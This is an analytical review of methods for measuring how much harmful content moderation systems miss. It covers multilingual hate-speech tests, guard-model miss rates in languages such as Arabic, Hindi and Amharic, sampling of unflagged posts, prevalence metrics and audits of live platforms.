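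Native speakers can instead write new examples to a shared template. Each writer might produce 20 threats, 20 implicit insults and 20 harmless posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, using the insults and targets common where they live. The auditor can then compare how often the system flags each type of post in each language. A large gap is fairly good evidence that the system is weaker in one language, though a small gap may only mean that one writer was subtler than another.

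Estimating how much real abuse a detector misses requires real posts, collected separately in each language and labelled by native speakers. But a performance gap between two such samples reflects differences in topic, sampling and labelling as well as the detector's ability, as the Bodo result illustrates. Good samples are also hard to build. AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, required more than 20 institutions, and it still has fewer than 200 examples of hate speech in some languages.

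Most of the works in the review (25 of 37) mix native, translated or machine-generated text, while eight use only native text. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, only seven focus on low-resource languages, and seven don't measure wrongful flags.

### Multilingual HateCheck

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) used the shared-template method to extend HateCheck to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. One native-speaking expert per language freely adapted the English sentences. The dataset has 36,582 short cases, about 70% of them hateful, grouped into 25 to 27 tests per language.

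Some of the content had to differ between languages. Each language's test set covers seven target groups, but the Hindi set includes lower-caste people and the Spanish and Portuguese sets include indigenous people. The researchers dropped the English tests of reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. They also added spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, including one for Arabizi, the informal way of typing Arabic in Latin characters.

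They tried the suite on a model that they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese hate speech. The results for two languages outside its training data are a good example of why a low FNR needs an FPR beside it:

| | Hindi | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| **Implicit insults missed** | 15% | 48% |
| **Neutral statements about a group wrongly flagged** | 51% | 20% |
| **Positive statements about a group wrongly flagged** | 60% | 24% |

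The model missed fewer implicit insults in Hindi, but it also flagged most of the compliments, so it probably tended to flag Hindi sentences that mention a group in general. In Arabic, the model had a more specific weakness. It missed 39% of the hateful sentences in Arabizi, compared with 14% of those in Arabic script with accepted alternative spellings.

Training in a language didn't guarantee good results either. The model had trained on both Spanish and Portuguese, but it missed 57% of the Spanish sentences containing slurs and 23% of the Portuguese ones. The slurs differ between the two languages, so the Spanish miss rate may be higher only because the Spanish test contains rarer words. Röttger and colleagues caution that their comparisons between languages are "not strictly like-for-like".

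The same caution applies to the labels. Three annotators checked every case, and at least two disagreed with the expert's label on 0.7% of the Italian cases but 21% of the French ones. The experts blamed most of these disagreements on annotators not following the guidelines, and kept their own labels. Using the majority vote instead would change the labels of 789 French cases but only 27 Italian ones, which could change the measured gap between the two languages even if the detector stayed the same.

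### Guard models in 11 languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested three recent guard models on the English and multilingual suites. The models were Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion, and PolyGuard with 7 billion. In each cell below, the first number is the share of implicit hate that the model missed. The second is the share of harmless look-alikes, such as sentences that quote hate speech to oppose it, that the model flagged.

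| | Small Qwen3Guard | Large Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 15.0% / 41.3% | 8.6% / 26.2% | 0.7% / 60.7% |
| **Spanish** | 19.3% / 48.9% | 9.3% / 30.5% | 4.3% / 63.5% |
| **Mandarin** | 27.9% / 40.0% | 24.3% / 23.0% | 5.7% / 61.2% |
| **Polish** | 42.1% / 43.5% | 18.6% / 31.1% | 2.9% / 63.9% |
| **Arabic** | 49.7% / 43.4% | 63.4% / 28.7% | 15.9% / 69.0% |
| **Hindi in Latin letters** | 72.1% / 22.7% | 77.1% / 19.9% | 40.0% / 56.7% |

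The larger Qwen3Guard missed less hate than the small one in English and the eight other languages where the small model already did best, but it missed more in Arabic and Hindi. The main problem in those two languages is that its scores rank hateful and harmless sentences too poorly for any threshold to separate them well. Averaged over the other nine languages, the AUC rose from 0.65 for the small model to 0.81 for the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than chance.

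Individual native speakers judged the same cases with a balanced accuracy of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so the sentences weren't impossible to judge. PolyGuard was trained on both languages, so including a language in the training data evidently wasn't enough to prevent these errors. PolyGuard wrongly flagged more cases in Arabic than in any other language and missed more implicit hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi, so Arabic speakers would suffer from both kinds of error.

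These models classify requests to chatbots, so hate speech on social media is outside their intended task. Each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate, so small differences are unreliable, but the gaps for Arabic and Hindi are too large to be due to chance. All three authors have ties to a company that develops harm-detection systems, but they didn't test its product.

### Tests on chatbot conversations

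Larger multilingual tests exist for the task guard models are meant to do. PolyGuardPrompts contains about 1,700 conversations in each of 17 languages, many of them translations. On the chatbots' answers in this set, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an FNR of 4.6% in English and 22.2% in Hindi for its multilingual guard. Across all the languages, this guard missed 360 unsafe answers, while a version trained only on PolyGuard's own data missed 1,531. Since 16.6% of the 29,053 answers are unsafe, the overall FNR must have been about 7.5% for the multilingual guard and 32% for the other version. The multilingual guard's FNR in Hindi is still about three times its overall rate.

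The labels may inflate some miss rates on this benchmark. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), PolyGuardPrompts marks harmless requests as harmful, including "Tell me a joke about men". Those labels make the developer's own model look worse, but the example does seem harmless. If the same faulty labels appear in every language, they should raise the miss rate in all of them, so they can't easily explain an 18-point gap, though poor Hindi translations might.

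The choice of benchmark can matter just as much. In *SingGuard* (2026), Meta's older Llama Guard 3 missed 42% of the harmful requests in PolyGuardPrompts and 71% of those in RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 28 languages. Its precision was about 95% on both because it flagged so little. *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares 11 guard models, sensibly accounts for this by highlighting a low false positive rate only if the model catches at least half of the unsafe content.

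Some systems fail almost completely outside the languages their developers had in mind. Mustafa and Wu cite RabakBench, a benchmark for Singapore, on which WildGuard had an F1 of 79% in Singlish and 2% in Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails had an F1 of 67% in Singlish and 0.06% in Chinese. A value this close to zero almost certainly means the system flagged hardly any of the harmful text. WildGuard's developers had evaluated it only in English, so its failure in Tamil isn't surprising, but a platform that tested it only on Singlish would have had no warning of that failure.

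### Measured misses in Ethiopia

In *From Detection to Counterspeech*, Chala (2026) measured missed hate speech in real posts in Amharic and Afan Oromo, Ethiopia's two most widely spoken languages. The posts came from public accounts on Facebook, X and TikTok between 2020 and 2025, a period that included the Tigray war. Two people labelled each post, resolved their disagreements and removed unclear cases, which left 838 posts, 597 of them hateful.

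Chala tested three classifiers. Perspective supports neither language, so it also received human translations into English. The second was AfroXLMR, a model for African languages that Chala trained on Amharic hate speech, and the third was a model built specifically for Amharic. These are their FNRs:

| | Amharic | Afan Oromo |
|---|---|---|
| **Perspective, original text** | no posts scored | no posts scored |
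| **Perspective, English translation** | 89% | 91% |
| **AfroXLMR** | 36% | 83% |
| **Amharic-only model** | 44% | not applicable |

The rates for Perspective cover only the translations it scored. It returned no score for 95 of the hateful posts, and counting those as misses raises its combined FNR from 90% to 91%. Counting unscored posts as misses in the original languages gives an FNR of 100%.

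AfroXLMR's worse result in Afan Oromo is good evidence that training on Amharic doesn't transfer well to Afan Oromo, but a model trained on Afan Oromo might do much better. Chala attributes the worse result to a shortage of data, since the model was the same in both languages. That conclusion is too strong, because the posts differed between the two languages and the Afan Oromo ones may have been harder. The paper is also inconsistent about whether AfriHate, the source of the Amharic training data, includes Afan Oromo.

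The FNRs may also be higher than they would be for ordinary posts. Chala deliberately sampled political activists and influencers as well as ordinary users, and masked explicit slurs, which probably made the hateful posts harder to catch. None of the three systems was a platform's own detector or a current LLM, so the study doesn't measure how much Amharic abuse Facebook or TikTok misses today.

In 2022, the campaign group Global Witness tested whether Facebook would detect hate speech in advertisements in Kenya. According to ARTICLE 19's *Kenya* (2022), a statement by the free-expression organisation, Facebook's systems failed in both Kiswahili and English. The result is evidence that Facebook missed hate speech, but not that it missed more in one language than in the other.

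### Interviews, surveys and testimony

Much of what we know about moderation in smaller languages comes from people's accounts rather than counts of missed posts. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-rights group, produced four such studies: *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (Bhatia and Elswah, 2025), and *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media*. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares their findings. The researchers interviewed users, moderators, activists and company representatives, and surveyed more than 560 frequent social media users.

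Some Quechua speakers said they posted in Quechua rather than Spanish because their Quechua posts often escaped moderation. Moderators said they had to review dialects other than their own, which led to many errors. Users in several regions changed letters, added emojis or avoided certain words to get around what they saw as unfair removals. These accounts suggest that detectors and reviewers miss harmful posts in these languages, but they don't provide an FNR. People who feel that a platform has wronged them may also be more willing to take part. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) covers the same four languages from a more technical angle, through interviews with 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in them.

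Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, reports a more detailed account of how misses can happen, from a former TikTok moderator in Kenya. The moderator spoke Amharic but had to judge videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and many other languages. He usually left a video up if the pictures looked fine and nobody had reported it. TikTok declined to say which African languages its AI tools cover. This is one person's experience, and Chamisa runs a company that builds moderation tools for African languages. The account also concerns human review, so the misses may not be failures of the automated detector.

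Accounts like these are most useful for choosing what to test. An auditor could test the Quechua speakers' claim by writing rule-breaking posts in both Quechua and Spanish, or add the altered spellings that users describe to a functional test. The 20 Ethiopian fact-checkers and activists whom Chala interviewed said that AI tools often fail on sarcasm, political slogans and religious phrases, and each could become a category in an Amharic test.

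### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

An earlier review, which Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR, used interviews and internal company data to examine Meta's moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. The review, published in September 2022, concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, while under-enforcement was greater for Hebrew content. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. Meta later introduced a Hebrew classifier.

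The review shows that a language can get too much enforcement because it has a detector, while another gets too little because it has none. It isn't evidence of today's error rates, and we can't infer from the new classifier's existence how many Hebrew posts it misses. A high rate of wrongful removals in Arabic also doesn't mean that Meta catches most Arabic violations. Elswah (2024), in *Does AI Understand Arabic?*, argues that Facebook over-moderates some Arabic content while leaving up other posts that break its rules.

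### Have large language models closed the gap?

LLMs learn from text in many languages, so they may need less training data for each one. Meta's announcement of much wider language coverage also suggests that the gap may be disappearing. The guard-model results partly support this. PolyGuard missed less than 6% of the implicit hate in nine of the eleven languages, and HaloGuard's additional training removed about three-quarters of the misses.

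But the same tests found large gaps in Arabic and Hindi, which have hundreds of millions of speakers. Using a larger Qwen3Guard model widened the difference in ranking ability between the best and worst languages. If capable models still fail in Arabic and Hindi, it would be optimistic to assume that they work in Quechua or Afan Oromo, for which developers have far less text.

The strongest counterargument is that all these guard models are small, and a platform could use one of the largest LLMs, which may do considerably better. Wang and Song's strong recent results don't settle this because they cover only English. Meta hasn't published hate speech results by language for its new systems. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report the accuracy of their moderation by official EU language, which leaves out Arabic, Hindi and Amharic. The open guard models tested so far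 have not closed the gap, and it remains unproven that larger LLMs have.

### A fair comparison of two languages

To compare a detector's performance in English and Amharic, an auditor can start with one written rule, such as a ban on attacking people for their ethnicity, and add examples from both languages. The rule stays the same even though the ethnic groups and the insults differ.

Several native speakers of each language then write 300 harmful posts (100 threats, 100 comparisons of people to animals and 100 implicit insults) and 300 harmless posts that resemble them. Using several writers makes it less likely that one person's style determines the result. A fifth of the Amharic posts are in Latin letters, to reflect informal writing. The posts in both languages should be about equally long, since some detectors cut off text sooner in some languages than in others.

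Other native speakers label the posts without knowing what the writers intended. Both languages need the same number of annotators, the same training and the same way of settling disagreements. It also helps to have a few bilingual annotators label posts in both languages. If they consistently disagree with only the Amharic team, the two teams may be applying the rule differently.

The auditor also has to state which outputs count as flags. Qwen3Guard can label a text "unsafe" or "controversial", and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* counted only "unsafe". Counting both would have flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless sentences in ten of the eleven languages. The same threshold can have different effects in different languages. One toxicity classifier in that study typically gave harmless sentences a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed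 54% of implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese. The auditor should therefore test at the thresholds the platform uses in each language and also report the AUC.

Finally, the auditor counts the posts whose language the detector doesn't recognise. In this invented result, those are the 60 harmful and 60 harmless Amharic posts in Latin letters:

| | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful posts** | 300 | 300 |
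| **Harmful posts in an unrecognised language** | 0 | 60 |
| **Harmful posts scored but not flagged** | 30 | 48 |
| **FNR among scored posts** | 10% | 20% |
| **FNR among all harmful posts** | 10% | 36% |
| **FPR among scored posts** | 5% | 5% |
| **FPR among all harmless posts** | 5% | 4% |

Leaving out the unrecognised posts would put the Amharic FNR at 20%, although 108 of the 300 harmful posts got through. Including them also lowers the Amharic FPR from 5% to 4%, because the detector can't wrongly flag a post it doesn't score. Reporting both versions separates two problems that need different fixes. The detector doesn't recognise Amharic in Latin letters, and when it does recognise Amharic, it misses harmful posts at twice the English rate.

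The 36% false negative rate (FNR) for Amharic depends on the auditor's decision to put a fifth of the posts in Latin letters. If half of the abusive Amharic posts on the platform are in Latin letters and the FNR for each script stays the same, the overall Amharic FNR would be 60%. The auditor needs a sample of live posts to find out the real share.

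## Estimating missed posts in live traffic

Prepared examples can show which kinds of post a detector tends to miss, but not what share of a platform's harmful posts it misses. To work out that share, an auditor has to know how many unflagged posts are harmful, but nobody reviews most of them.

Platforms often publish a figure that leaves out these unseen misses. Meta's *Proactive rate* describes one such figure, which divides the content Meta found before users reported it by all the content it acted on. Suppose a detector finds 960 harmful posts, users report another 40, and 2,000 more stay up unreported. The platform's proactive rate is 960 out of 1,000, or 96%, but the detector's FNR is 68% because it missed 2,040 of the 3,000 harmful posts.

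The proactive rate can also rise when detection hasn't improved. If discouraged users report only 10 posts instead of 40, the rate rises to 99%, but the detector still misses 68% of the harmful posts. Meta notes that its proactive rate, which is as high as 99% in some categories, doesn't reflect the violations the company failed to detect.

### Why reports and appeals can't replace a sample

User reports reveal a missed post only if someone saw it, recognised it as harmful and thought it worth reporting. Dobi and colleagues point out that people who look for harmful content have little reason to report it. At Pinterest, they found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and harmful content's share of views.

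Willingness to report probably also differs between groups. A community with an active campaign against online abuse may report hundreds of posts, while people whose earlier reports were ignored may stop reporting. These differences matter more at Meta than they used to because, according to the digital rights organisation SMEX, the company announced in January 2025 that it would wait for user reports before acting on less harmful violations.

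Appeals mostly reveal wrongful removals rather than missed posts. Users whose posts are removed usually learn of the removal and have a reason to object, but nobody gets a notice when the detector misses a post. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. If those roughly 50 million reversals mainly concern removals and suspensions, they reveal little about the harmful posts that stayed up.

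Checking the detector's flags doesn't help estimate missed posts, because samples of content a platform has acted on, such as those described in Meta's *Precision* (2025), can't contain any.

### Sampling the unflagged posts

The most direct solution is to read a random sample of the posts that the detector didn't flag. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts in a month. The detector flags 10,000, and a check of the flags suggests that 8,000 are correct. The auditor then draws 2,000 posts at random from the 990,000 unflagged ones, and annotators find that 10 of them are harmful:

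estimated misses = 10/2,000 × 990,000 = 4,950

estimated FNR = 4,950 / (4,950 + 8,000) = 38%

Ten harmful posts are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% Wilson confidence interval, which works fairly well for rare events, puts the harmful share of the unflagged posts between 0.27% and 0.92%. That is about 2,700 to 9,100 misses, or an FNR of 25% to 53%. The true FNR range is slightly wider because the 8,000 correct flags are also an estimate. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors is simpler and gives an FNR of 19% to 50%, but it is less reliable with so few hits.

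The sample has to come from a complete list of the month's posts, including any that users or moderators later deleted, with the detector's decision recorded at a fixed time. A sample of only the posts still online at the end of the month will leave out misses that moderators removed after somebody reported them in the first week.

Because there are so few harmful posts, annotators who wrongly marked one harmless post in a thousand as harmful would add about 990 misses that don't exist and raise the FNR from 38% to 43%. A specialist should therefore check every post marked as harmful, which takes little time when there are only ten.

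*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) uses "false negative rate" for the share of unflagged posts that are harmful, which is 0.5% in this example. A reader who took that figure for the share of harmful posts that the detector misses would underestimate that share by a factor of 76.

Wei and colleagues also calculated how many posts an auditor must label to be 95% confident of getting within 20% of the true share. The auditor needs 1,532 posts if the share is 5.9%, 9,508 if it is 1%, and 95,941 if it is 0.1%. By the same formula, the example here would need about 19,100, and getting that precision for each of eight target groups would take far more.

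### Reading more of the borderline posts

Stratified sampling can reduce the work. The auditor divides the unflagged posts into bands, usually by a classifier's score, samples each band separately and adds up the estimates. Suppose 40,000 of the 990,000 unflagged posts scored just below the threshold and the other 950,000 scored lower. The auditor labels 1,000 posts from each band:

| | Posts in band | Sampled | Harmful in sample | Estimated misses | Standard error |
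|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Borderline scores** | 40,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 380 |
| **Lower scores** | 950,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 950 | 950 |
| **Both** | 990,000 | 2,000 | 101 | 4,950 | 1,020 |

The estimate is the same as before, and so is the number of posts to label, but the standard error of the missed count has fallen from about 1,560 to 1,020. A simple random sample would need about 4,700 posts to do as well. The standard errors come from this formula, where N is the number of posts in a band, n is the number sampled and p is the harmful share of the sample:

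standard error = √(sum over bands of N² × p × (1 − p) / n)

The lower band's estimate is fragile because it depends on a single harmful post. The estimated FNR would have been 33% if the annotators had found none and 42% if they had found two. The standard error of 950 is equally fragile because it depends on the same post. If the band really contained 2,850 misses, the true FNR would be 46%, but a sample of 1,000 would still turn up one harmful post or none about a fifth of the time. An exact confidence interval for this band alone runs from about 25 misses to about 5,300, so the auditor should report that range and not rely on the standard error.

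In this example, the best division of the 2,000 labels is roughly 570 borderline posts and 1,430 lower-scoring ones, which reduces the standard error to about 940. The borderline band gets fewer labels, even though the hits are there, because it already contributes little uncertainty. Auditors don't know the share of harmful posts in each band in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample in every band and using the results to allocate the remaining labels. They add one imaginary harmful post and one imaginary harmless post to each pilot so that a band with no hits is still sampled further.

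A test of stratified sampling used comments from news sites, with a simple keyword filter as the detector. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments. The best versions of stratified sampling needed about half as many labels as random sampling to measure the share it caught.

The researchers then applied the method to real moderation, estimating what share of personal attacks six Reddit communities had removed in December 2022. Recall was about 10% in r/politics and 84% in r/legaladvice. Both figures are upper bounds, because the researchers couldn't see the removed comments and assumed that every one was a personal attack. This assumption especially inflates the figure for r/legaladvice, whose moderators remove many comments for being off topic. The published confidence intervals also look too narrow for 400 labelled comments per community, though wider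 intervals would not account for a difference this large. The results include removals by human moderators, so they measure each community's moderation as a whole rather than a detector.

### When the score works worse for one group

Wei and colleagues explain that a stratified estimate stays unbiased even when the score is biased or inaccurate, because people label the sampled posts and each score band is weighted by its size. A bad score only makes the estimate less precise. But in an audit of uneven misses, that loss of precision can fall almost entirely on the estimate for the group that the detector serves worst.

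Suppose the 4,000 borderline misses are all attacks on group A, while the 950 lower-scoring ones are all attacks on group B, because the classifier doesn't recognise the code words people use for B. Of the 8,000 correct flags, 7,500 are attacks on A and 500 are attacks on B. The true FNR is 35% for A and 66% for B. The auditor will find about 100 missed attacks on A, which is enough to estimate A's FNR. For B, a sample of 1,000 lower-scoring posts will contain one missed attack on average, but 37% of such samples will contain none, and the auditor would then estimate B's FNR as zero.

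It helps to divide the lower band by wording or language as well as by score. The auditor could separate posts that contain B's name or code words supplied by members of the group, or posts in a language the detector handles badly. Perhaps 20,000 of the 950,000 posts would qualify, and they would contain 760 of the 950 missed attacks. A sample of 500 of them should then contain about 19 missed attacks. The word list can be crude because annotators still decide what is harmful. But the auditor also has to keep sampling the remaining 930,000 posts, or the FNR will leave out attacks whose wording isn't on the list.

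### Prevalence and the violative view rate

Several large platforms already sample live traffic, but they do it to estimate prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. A rule-breaking post with a million views affects prevalence a million times as much as one with a single view.

YouTube's version is the violative view rate, which Barnett (2021) describes in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google paid for. YouTube sorts views into five strata, four based on a classifier's score and one for videos that have no score yet. Every day it samples thousands of views, and trained reviewers judge the videos. It adjusts the size of each stratum's sample according to the violation rates of the previous 90 days.

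Barnett checked the method on an invented population with a violative view rate of 0.2%. With 4,000 sampled views, the standard deviation of the daily estimate was 0.054 percentage points, whereas a simple random sample would have given about 0.071. Using nine strata instead of five barely improved it. YouTube's actual rate was between 0.17% and 0.20% in each quarter from the start of 2020 to early 2021. (The review's conclusion gives it as 0.01%, which contradicts its own table.)

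Pinterest samples content with a probability that increases with its views and its risk score. This raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues then weight each item by the inverse of its probability of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much. A single violation with a low risk score can still dominate a day's estimate because its weight is very large.

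A sample like this can help compare audience groups. Pinterest stores each item's view count by country, so it can calculate prevalence by country without drawing new samples. Small audiences are still hard to measure. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% of the average. For a country that supplies 1% of the effective sample, the smallest detectable change would be about ten times as large.

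Low prevalence doesn't imply a low FNR. Suppose a detector misses 100 harmful posts, and they get 500 of a platform's 1,000,000 views. Prevalence is then 0.05%, the same figure that *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) gave for hate speech. If the detector blocked another 900 harmful posts before anyone saw them, its FNR is 10%. If it blocked only 25, its FNR is 80%. Prevalence is 0.05% in both cases because blocked posts get no views.

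Prevalence is even less informative about a small target group. If very few posts attack the group, the prevalence of those attacks will be close to zero even if the detector misses all of them. Communities with similar prevalence can also differ in recall. Wei and colleagues found that personal attacks made up 3% of the visible comments in r/sex and 4% in r/pcmasterrace, but they estimated recall at 41% in the first and 18% in the second.

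Prevalence can also stay nearly flat while enforcement changes a lot. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta was removing much less content in early 2025 than before, yet the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose only from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the increase to a spike in violations in March.

Conversely, prevalence can change when the detector hasn't, because reviewing practices or the rules have changed. In late 2025, the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that a stricter policy on online gambling slightly increased the violative view rate in 2025.

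A platform that samples posts to measure the prevalence of harmful content could also estimate the false negative rate with little extra work. It would need to weight the sampled posts equally instead of by views, record which ones the detector had flagged, and add the harmful posts that it blocked before anyone saw them.

### Limits from existing records

Reports can establish a minimum number of missed posts, but they can't be used to estimate the total. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) explains how to calculate that minimum. All three authors work at Meta, and the paper is theoretical and uses no platform data.

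If a platform leaves a post up and later removes it because of a user report, it has in effect conceded a miss. There may be many more misses, but there can't be fewer. Expressed as an FNR, the limit is:

FNR ≥ (1 − d) × C / (T + (1 − d) × C)

Here, T is the number of harmful posts that the platform's systems removed, C is the number that the systems left up and the platform later removed after a report, and d is the largest plausible share of those later removals that weren't real misses. With T = 960, C = 40 and d = 0, the FNR is at least 4%, so recall is at most 96%, which is the proactive rate from the earlier example. The proactive rate is therefore better understood as an upper limit on recall. In that example the limit is very loose, since the actual recall is 32%.

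If the platform doesn't know how many of its removals were correct, it can use all of them as T, which lowers the minimum but keeps it valid. In one of the paper's examples, a platform makes 1,000,000 removals and confirms 140,000 misses. Its recall is then at most 87.7%, so it can't have met a 95% target.

Successful appeals similarly give a minimum rate for the other error, wrongful removals. If a platform reverses 47,000 of 1,000,000 removals, at least 4.7% were wrong, so it has missed a target of no more than 3%. It would still have missed the target if just over a third of the reversals were themselves mistakes.

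The method avoids the usual objection that people who report or appeal aren't typical. As Agarwal and colleagues put it, "Selection makes a bound loose; it cannot reverse it." It does depend on other assumptions, though:

- The later removals must concern the same set of posts as T (the same policy, language and period, for example), and each post may count only once.
- The second review must use the same evidence and the same version of the rule. If the rule became stricter in between, a later removal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong.
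- T must include every system that removes this kind of content. If it covers only one of several, the minimum FNR will come out too high.
- A platform can only miss a target that it set beforehand for that same set of posts.

The third assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy, because large platforms run many systems side by side. A platform can also easily lower its minimum FNR by rejecting more user reports, which makes C smaller but leaves more harmful posts up. A low minimum therefore isn't evidence that the detector works well.

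Agarwal and colleagues state that the method can't evaluate discrimination. To see why, suppose a detector catches 600 attacks on each of two groups, A and B, and misses 400, so the FNR is 40% for both. Users successfully report 200 of the missed attacks on A but only 20 of those on B. Counting only the reported misses gives a minimum FNR of 25% for A and 3% for B. An auditor comparing these figures would conclude that A gets worse protection, when the only difference is that users report more of the missed attacks on A.

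An auditor can still use the minimum to compare groups by combining it with a sample. If sampling shows that A's FNR is no higher than 15%, and B's confirmed misses put its FNR at 25% or more, the detector is doing worse for B, because the highest plausible FNR for A is below the lowest possible FNR for B.

Records are also a useful check on the sample. In the earlier example, the interval's upper limit was about 9,100 misses. If the platform's records showed 12,000 confirmed misses among the same posts, at least one of the sample, the labels or the records would be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this check mostly tests the measurement rather than the quality of moderation. If a detector gets worse and the sample correctly reflects it, the upper limit on misses also rises, so the records remain consistent with the sample.

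### Tests on live platforms

Outsiders rarely have access to a platform's unflagged posts or its internal records. But they can collect harmful posts that are online, report some of them and see what the platform removes.

The World Jewish Congress published a test of this kind in August 2026, described in The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging*. Between February 2025 and April 2026, members of Jewish communities across Europe used an app to submit 754 antisemitic posts from six platforms and record whether they had also reported them to the platform. When researchers checked in May 2026, 613 of the posts were still online. About 19% of the posts users had reported were gone, compared with about 18% of the posts they hadn't reported.

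The test can't establish that reporting was pointless, despite these two figures, because the participants chose which posts to report. They reported 76% of the 259 Facebook posts, and Facebook removed only 13.9% of all 259. They reported far fewer on Instagram and X. Because so many of the reported posts were on a platform that removed little, the combined figures could hide an effect on other platforms. TikTok removed 70.6% of the reported posts, compared with 64.4% of all the TikTok posts, so reporting may have made some difference there.

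The 81% of posts that stayed online is not an FNR, because participants could only submit posts they had seen, so any post that a detector blocked at upload couldn't enter the data. With 754 misses, the FNR would be about 10% if the detectors had blocked 7,000 similar posts, and 75% if they had blocked 250. The participants also applied the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism instead of the platforms' rules. All 28 posts comparing Israeli policy to Nazism stayed online, but some platforms may allow such comparisons, in which case those posts aren't misses.

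The choice of posts can greatly change the result. CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, found that platforms removed 52.53% of the antisemitic content reported in 2025, according to Israel National News. That is more than twice the rate in the World Jewish Congress test, which covered the same subject in much the same period. CyberWell is a trusted partner of Meta, TikTok and YouTube, so platforms may treat its reports differently, and it presumably selects posts differently too. According to CyberWell's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), platforms removed about half of the content that blamed Jews for crises or violent events, but typically only when it overlapped with antisemitic tropes that their rules already covered.

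Differences like these also make it risky to infer a trend. In 2021, the campaign group CCDH reported 714 antisemitic posts to platforms, which failed to act on 84% of them, according to its report *Failure to Protect*. That is close to the 81% from 2026, but the two tests used different posts, platforms and waiting times, so the similarity is not evidence that moderation has stayed the same.

A better test would control who reports what. ADL, a US organisation that fights antisemitism, had ordinary accounts report posts, then reported the same posts seven days later as a trusted flagger, a status that gives reports priority. Because the posts are the same, differences between posts can't explain why a platform acts on one report and ignores the other. To measure the effect of reporting itself, an auditor could collect 400 rule-breaking posts, half attacking one group and half another, and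 report a randomly chosen half of each set. If 30% of the reported posts and 12% of the others disappeared within two weeks, the effect of reporting would be about 18 percentage points. The auditor could then compare that effect between the two groups and report the remaining posts. This design still can't show how many posts a platform's detector misses, because it only tests how the platform responds to posts the detector has already missed.

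### Appeals Centre Europe

People in the EU can also take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, reviews posts that a platform has left up and decides whether they break the platform's own rules, which makes its decisions more relevant to missed violations than tests that use an outside definition. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), it reviewed 1,433 posts between April 2025 and March 2026 that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up. It disagreed with the platform on 1,006 of them, or 70%:

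| | Posts reviewed | Decisions overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TikTok** | 291 | 242 | 83% |
| **Instagram** | 565 | 418 | 74% |
| **Facebook** | 385 | 235 | 61% |
| **YouTube** | 192 | 111 | 58% |

These figures cover only posts that the Centre read. When a platform doesn't supply the disputed content, the Centre may rule for the user by default, and counting those rulings would have inflated the rates.

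The 1,006 decisions are good evidence that platforms leave up a substantial number of posts that break their rules, even after someone has pointed them out. They don't show that platforms miss 70% of hate speech, or that TikTok misses more than YouTube, because the overturn rate depends on which posts people dispute. Suppose two platforms each leave up 10,000 hateful posts. A campaign group disputes its 100 clearest examples from one platform and wins 90, while ordinary users dispute 100 less clear-cut posts on the other and win 50. The overturn rates are 90% and 50%, although both platforms left up the same number of hateful posts.

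Three organisations, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, supplied more than 1,000 of the cases the Centre reviewed about posts that platforms had left up. It overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the Slovak group's cases, 64% of the Polish group's and 67% of the Belgian group's. In another set of disputes, about racist comments on Instagram around a Liverpool–Galatasaray football match, it overturned the platform's decision in all 20 cases it had reviewed. The differences may be due as much to how each group picked its cases as to the platforms. Access is also uneven, because the disputed post can be in most EU languages but complainants must fill in a form in one of seven, which don't include Slovak.

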